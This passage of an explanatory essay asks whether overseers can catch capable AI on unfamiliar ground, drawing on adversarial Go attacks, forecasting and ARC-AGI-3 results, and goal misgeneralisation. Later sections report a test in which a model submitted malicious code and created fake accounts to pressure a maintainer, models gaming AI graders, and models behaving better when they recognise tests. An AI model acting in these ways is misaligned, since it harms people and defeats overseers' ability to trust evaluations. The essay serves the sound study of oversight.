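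The ban has a drawback, because outsiders could also use statistics on individual judges to discover a biased one. It is less clear how much predictive power the ban removes. Medvedeva and colleagues predicted outcomes with 65 per cent accuracy from judges' surnames alone, but Lera and colleagues found that judges' records added little to predictions based on everything else in a case. Neither study used French cases. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, the creator of the French legal analytics site SupraLegem, says that judges' names added nothing to the site's kind of analysis but made misuse easier.

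The ban also probably gives local lawyers an advantage. A local lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for twenty years still remembers what they learned about that judge, while a newcomer loses the software that might have made up for this lack of experience.

A French working group has since recommended that public databases omit the names of judges, clerks and lawyers, in response to threats against judges (Ministère de la Justice, *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice*, 2025). Legal publishers and software companies could get fuller versions under licence, and the ban on profiling would stay.

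A criminal justice bill then included a provision to hide the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks, but the National Assembly voted in June 2026 to delete it. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues argued in *Amendement n° 26* (2026) that rich companies could rebuild the missing information while citizens and independent researchers could not. Houlié added in *Amendement n° 6* (2026) that lawyers need full access to decisions to defend their clients and that the public needs it to predict how courts will apply the law.

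Other remedies would leave the software in use. According to the Assemblée nationale, a January 2018 report for the justice ministry recommended transparency rules, light public supervision and certification for predictive tools. Engstrom and Gelbach think a ban like the French one would be hard or impossible to enforce in the United States. They suggest that a judge deciding whether to move a case could instead order the parties to disclose their programs' predictions, or even the code. Both sides would then have the same information, but litigants would have less reason to pay for good software if they had to share its results.

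## Whether human overseers can use unfamiliar ground

People who oversee an AI system test it, question it and check its work, though it may be more capable than they are. Unlike litigants and chess players, they choose the tasks and the settings, can run the same system thousands of times, and needn't tell it what is coming. If a capable AI still has gaps in its coverage, its overseers ought to be well placed to find them.

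Pelrine only had to win his games of Go, but an overseer has to find out how a system will behave once people depend on it, often with no equivalent of a final score. Anyone could see that KataGo had lost its ring of stones, but someone who asks an AI an unfamiliar question may not know whether the answer is right.

### Why a known weakness can help or hurt

The hope that overseers have an advantage comes largely from the Go programs. Gleave and colleagues conclude that worst-case robustness, meaning how well a system copes with the situations that suit it least, generally lags behind average performance. KataGo's weaknesses persisted as it became more capable, although many people had expected such weaknesses to disappear as systems improved.

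An overseer can also query a fixed copy of the system as often as needed. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a critic objected to using millions of queries because of doubts about whose win it would be. An overseer need not worry about who gets the credit. OpenAI's GPT-Red searches for weaknesses in a similar way.

Repetition alone doesn't achieve much, though. If a system fails in one case out of a thousand, an overseer who runs *n* independent cases sees at least one failure with probability

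1 − 0.999^*n*,

which is 63 per cent after 1,000 cases and 95 per cent after 3,000. But ordinary cases may include almost none of the kind that causes trouble, just as KataGo's training games included almost no large rings. The overseer's queries are valuable mainly because each one can guide the next.

The last commenter in the Go discussion used a joke to argue for leaving weaknesses alone. Researchers had found a way to detect and remove a weakness that people could exploit, and the commenter cheered, since nobody would want a Death Star with a vulnerable exhaust port, the flaw that lets the rebels destroy it in *Star Wars*. The commenter's point was that if people ever need to stop a system more capable than they are, a weakness they know about might be their best chance.

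In an essay published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Gleave and colleagues emphasise the opposite. Developers often train one AI on ratings from a second. If the second has blind spots, the first may earn higher ratings by exploiting them than by doing the task properly. Training then reinforces that behaviour and can produce a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not an experiment.

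A blind spot helps overseers when it is in the system they are checking, but hurts them when it is in a system they use to do the checking. Overseers who can't read everything a system produces will need AI help, so they will probably face both kinds. Anyone else who discovers a weakness can also exploit it.

Whether human overseers can use unfamiliar ground depends largely on how many weaknesses the AI has. The Go post described two possibilities in 2023. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The adversaries researchers have trained since then support the second possibility, at least for Go. For general-purpose models, researchers can look for tasks that are new to the models and test whether people still do better at them.

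### Forecasting

No model's training data can include next month's news, so forecasting looks like ground that an AI can't have covered. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares bots with professional forecasters on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 80 per cent and the bots 65.5 per cent, the bots score about −20.

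Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question for a team of leading bots in six seasons.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 0.26 is equivalent to the difference between 80 per cent and 79.8 per cent. It isn't statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the summer result was in effect a tie. The best people still have a small edge as individuals. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

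The events were new to the models, but their training data often included similar ones. A model trained on text about many years of car sales has a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next quarter, and a bot can look up recent news before it answers. In the terms used for games, learned coverage and searched coverage make up for the lack of a stored answer.

A second comparison is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that works with many of those people, replies that the human results date from July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The objection is fair. The human results stayed fixed while the programs kept improving,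 which is the reverse of the usual situation in this subject. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which both sides forecast during the same season.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games designed to be unlike anything a player has met before. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and must work out even what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided resemblances to existing games. They published 25 of the games and kept private the other 110, which are harder and deliberately different.

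Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some newcomers solved each one. An average person would probably not finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by their number of actions and take someone slightly better than the middle as the human baseline. If that person needed *h* actions and the AI needed *a*, the AI scores

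(*h*/*a*)^2,

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores only 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because the first is a kind of tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck.

When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The later figures below come from ARC Prize's results page.

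| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Arimaa held out against computers for eleven years, but the ARC-AGI-3 games did so for less than six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

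Part of the improvement came from a change in how testers ran the models. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent that way and 99.9 per cent with a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also needed the second setup.

OpenAI had noticed the effect before GPT-6 came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The early scores therefore partly reflected the test setup, not just whether models could learn an unfamiliar game.

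The early models also had real difficulties. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that beat a level without learning how the game worked, so they couldn't build on that success in the next level. Astra's 62.7 per cent under the standard arrangement was still far above any score from the spring.

It is unclear how unfamiliar the games still were by September. The foundation suspects that the puzzles from its two earlier benchmarks, or very similar ones, had entered the training of leading models. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's use of the correct numbering for the puzzles' colours without being given it. The foundation also warns that developers could raise a model's score on the new games by training it on many imitations. If such training explains much of the improvement, a different type of game might still defeat the models. If they have become better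 at learning new games in general, overseers will find it much harder to invent such a game.

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of what people do outside games.

### Judging research proposals

People have kept a larger lead in judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

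Baig and colleagues produced the proposals with Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched another's an estimated 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the discussions and after Baig and colleagues had discarded preferences that the researchers weren't confident about. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The researchers agreed on the remaining 92 pairs an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

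The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 per cent of the pairs. A model that guessed would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was less than two standard deviations above chance. It did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how directly each one answered it.

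Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell which model has the best judgement.

This seems to be the best current example of ground on which experts do better than leading models, but the answer key is the researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the 184 projects (fewer if some were repeated) to see which succeeded. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. There is no particular reason to think this happened, since models that score near chance probably just have poor judgement, but the test couldn't detect it.

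### Models that adapt during a task

KataGo's network did not change during a game, and it lost to the same trap again in the next one. A current language model can change its approach during a task when its first idea fails. ARC Prize describes how Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. An overseer who leads such a model onto unfamiliar ground may have an advantage only for the first few minutes.

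However, the overseer can repeat those minutes by starting a new session with the same copy of the model. What the model works out during a task normally doesn't change its network, so it starts the new session without that knowledge, while the overseer remembers what happened last time. A question that confused the model early in one session will probably confuse it early in the next. This advantage shrinks if the system keeps notes between sessions, or if its developers train it on records of earlier ones. Libratus's developers did something similar each night, and the professionals' discoveries soon stopped working.

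Overseers can also limit what a model remembers within a session. The two scores for Astra suggest that this can make a large difference. But people will use the model with its usual memory, so its failures without it may not predict what will go wrong in practice.

### When the ground is new to the overseer as well

Shuffling the starting pieces in Chess960 weakened the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained, but it weakened the network's human opponents about as much. Overseers face the same problem whenever they choose a task they don't understand well. The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE at first disagreed with one another nearly half the time, even though they were working in their own field.

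Anthropic took this problem into account when it built AI agents to do alignment research. It cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement fail to catch its errors. Anthropic therefore gave its agents problems whose solutions could be tested against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by a person.

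Like a chess player who prepares a sideline at home, an overseer can often choose a task that is new to the AI but has an answer the overseer can check. The designer of an ARC game knows how to win it. A scientist can ask about an experiment whose result is unpublished, and a forecaster can check a prediction after the event. Someone who asks about a subject that nobody understands doesn't have this advantage.

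Tasks that an overseer can mark reliably may not stay unfamiliar to the AI for long, because developers can train on them too. The ARC Prize Foundation observes that current reasoning models do well wherever the underlying model knows enough about a subject and training can supply an exact signal of whether an answer is correct. On tasks that nobody can mark reliably, the AI may stay weak for longer, but the overseer will have trouble showing that its answers are wrong.

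The three comparisons fit this pattern. ARC games have definite winning conditions, forecasting questions eventually have definite answers, and models caught up on both within about a year. On TASTE, where expert opinion is the only standard, they were still well behind in August 2026. Three examples aren't many, though, and models may just improve later at tasks judged only by expert opinion. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

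Secrecy can slow the process. The foundation gives the games for its official competition to very few partners, and it keeps a separate set for testing commercial models because sending a game through a company's service carries some risk of a leak. A private test is a bit like an opening surprise, since each use may make the next model more likely to be familiar with it.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

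An AI's trained good conduct, like its skill, may fail on unfamiliar ground, and it may fail even when the skill does not.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a computer game called CoinRun. They trained an agent to run past obstacles and collect a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles competently, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same actions, so the agent would have received the same rewards for pursuing either goal.

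In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported similar results the same year. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points. They also gave a language model examples of sums with unknown values, in which the model had to ask the user for each value before calculating the answer. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still asked needless questions such as "What's 6?"

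Wu's explanation of how KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring has the same structure. However, KataGo's error made it lose, while the CoinRun agent was still good at the game but used its skill for the wrong purpose.

Apart from the language model, these were small agents in simple settings, and we can't infer from the experiments how often a current model would behave this way. They do show that an overseer shouldn't assume an AI on unfamiliar ground will be weaker and therefore safer. Mowshowitz describes a milder version of the same combination when he complains that Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wants.

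This is a strong argument against relying on unfamiliar ground to keep control of an AI while it is doing real work, but also for exploring such ground in tests beforehand. Langosco and colleagues discovered the wrong goal only because they moved the coin, and testers have to think of such a change before they can find the weakness. They also found that placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels reduced the problem considerably, so a weakness found in testing can sometimes be corrected with a fairly small change to training.

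Such tests need proper isolation. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking. The institute says no harm resulted.

### Tests that models recognise as tests

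A model may behave better when it recognises that somebody is testing it. An overseer could then easily mistake how the model behaves under observation for how it behaves in general.

Such results are hard to interpret, as the institute's October 2026 report on the incident shows. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked no less often. When they asked the model about the attack separately, its answers often described the attack as harmful.

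The attacks might be excusable if the model took the whole scenario for an exercise. The replays are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out, because a model that expects false statements in a test may not have believed what the researchers told it.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and they also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at spotting tests, or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, the overseer observes misbehaviour at a rate of

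0.05 × (1 − *r*).

When the model recognises 80 per cent of the tests (*r* = 0.80), the observed rate is 1 per cent. If a later version recognises 95 per cent, the rate falls to 0.25 per cent. The model then appears four times as safe, although its conduct in real use hasn't changed.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test is only a partial remedy, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore separately examine how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so. In their scenarios, the model is a research assistant inside a leading AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1.

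A new setting can help overseers test a model, because the model won't have seen that particular test in training. But the further a setting departs from ordinary work, the more artificial it may look. A scenario with an exposed password and an unusually trusting manager is new, but it is also fairly obviously a test. Basing tests on real tasks could make them harder to recognise, but the model is most likely to have seen those situations in training, so overseers have to choose how much unfamiliarity to give up for realism.

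Failures are usually easier to interpret than successes. If a model does something harmful in a new setting, the overseer knows the model can do it and can repeat the run, changing one detail at a time, to find the cause. But the overseer should still check whether the cause was an artificial feature of the test, as the missing memory partly was in the ARC games.

If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs without recognising any of them as a test, the overseer can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand similar situations. A service that handles a million of these a day could still have almost a thousand daily failures. The runs give no upper limit on the failure rate in other kinds of situation, just as KataGo's victories in ordinary games gave no upper limit on how often it would lose to the ring attack.
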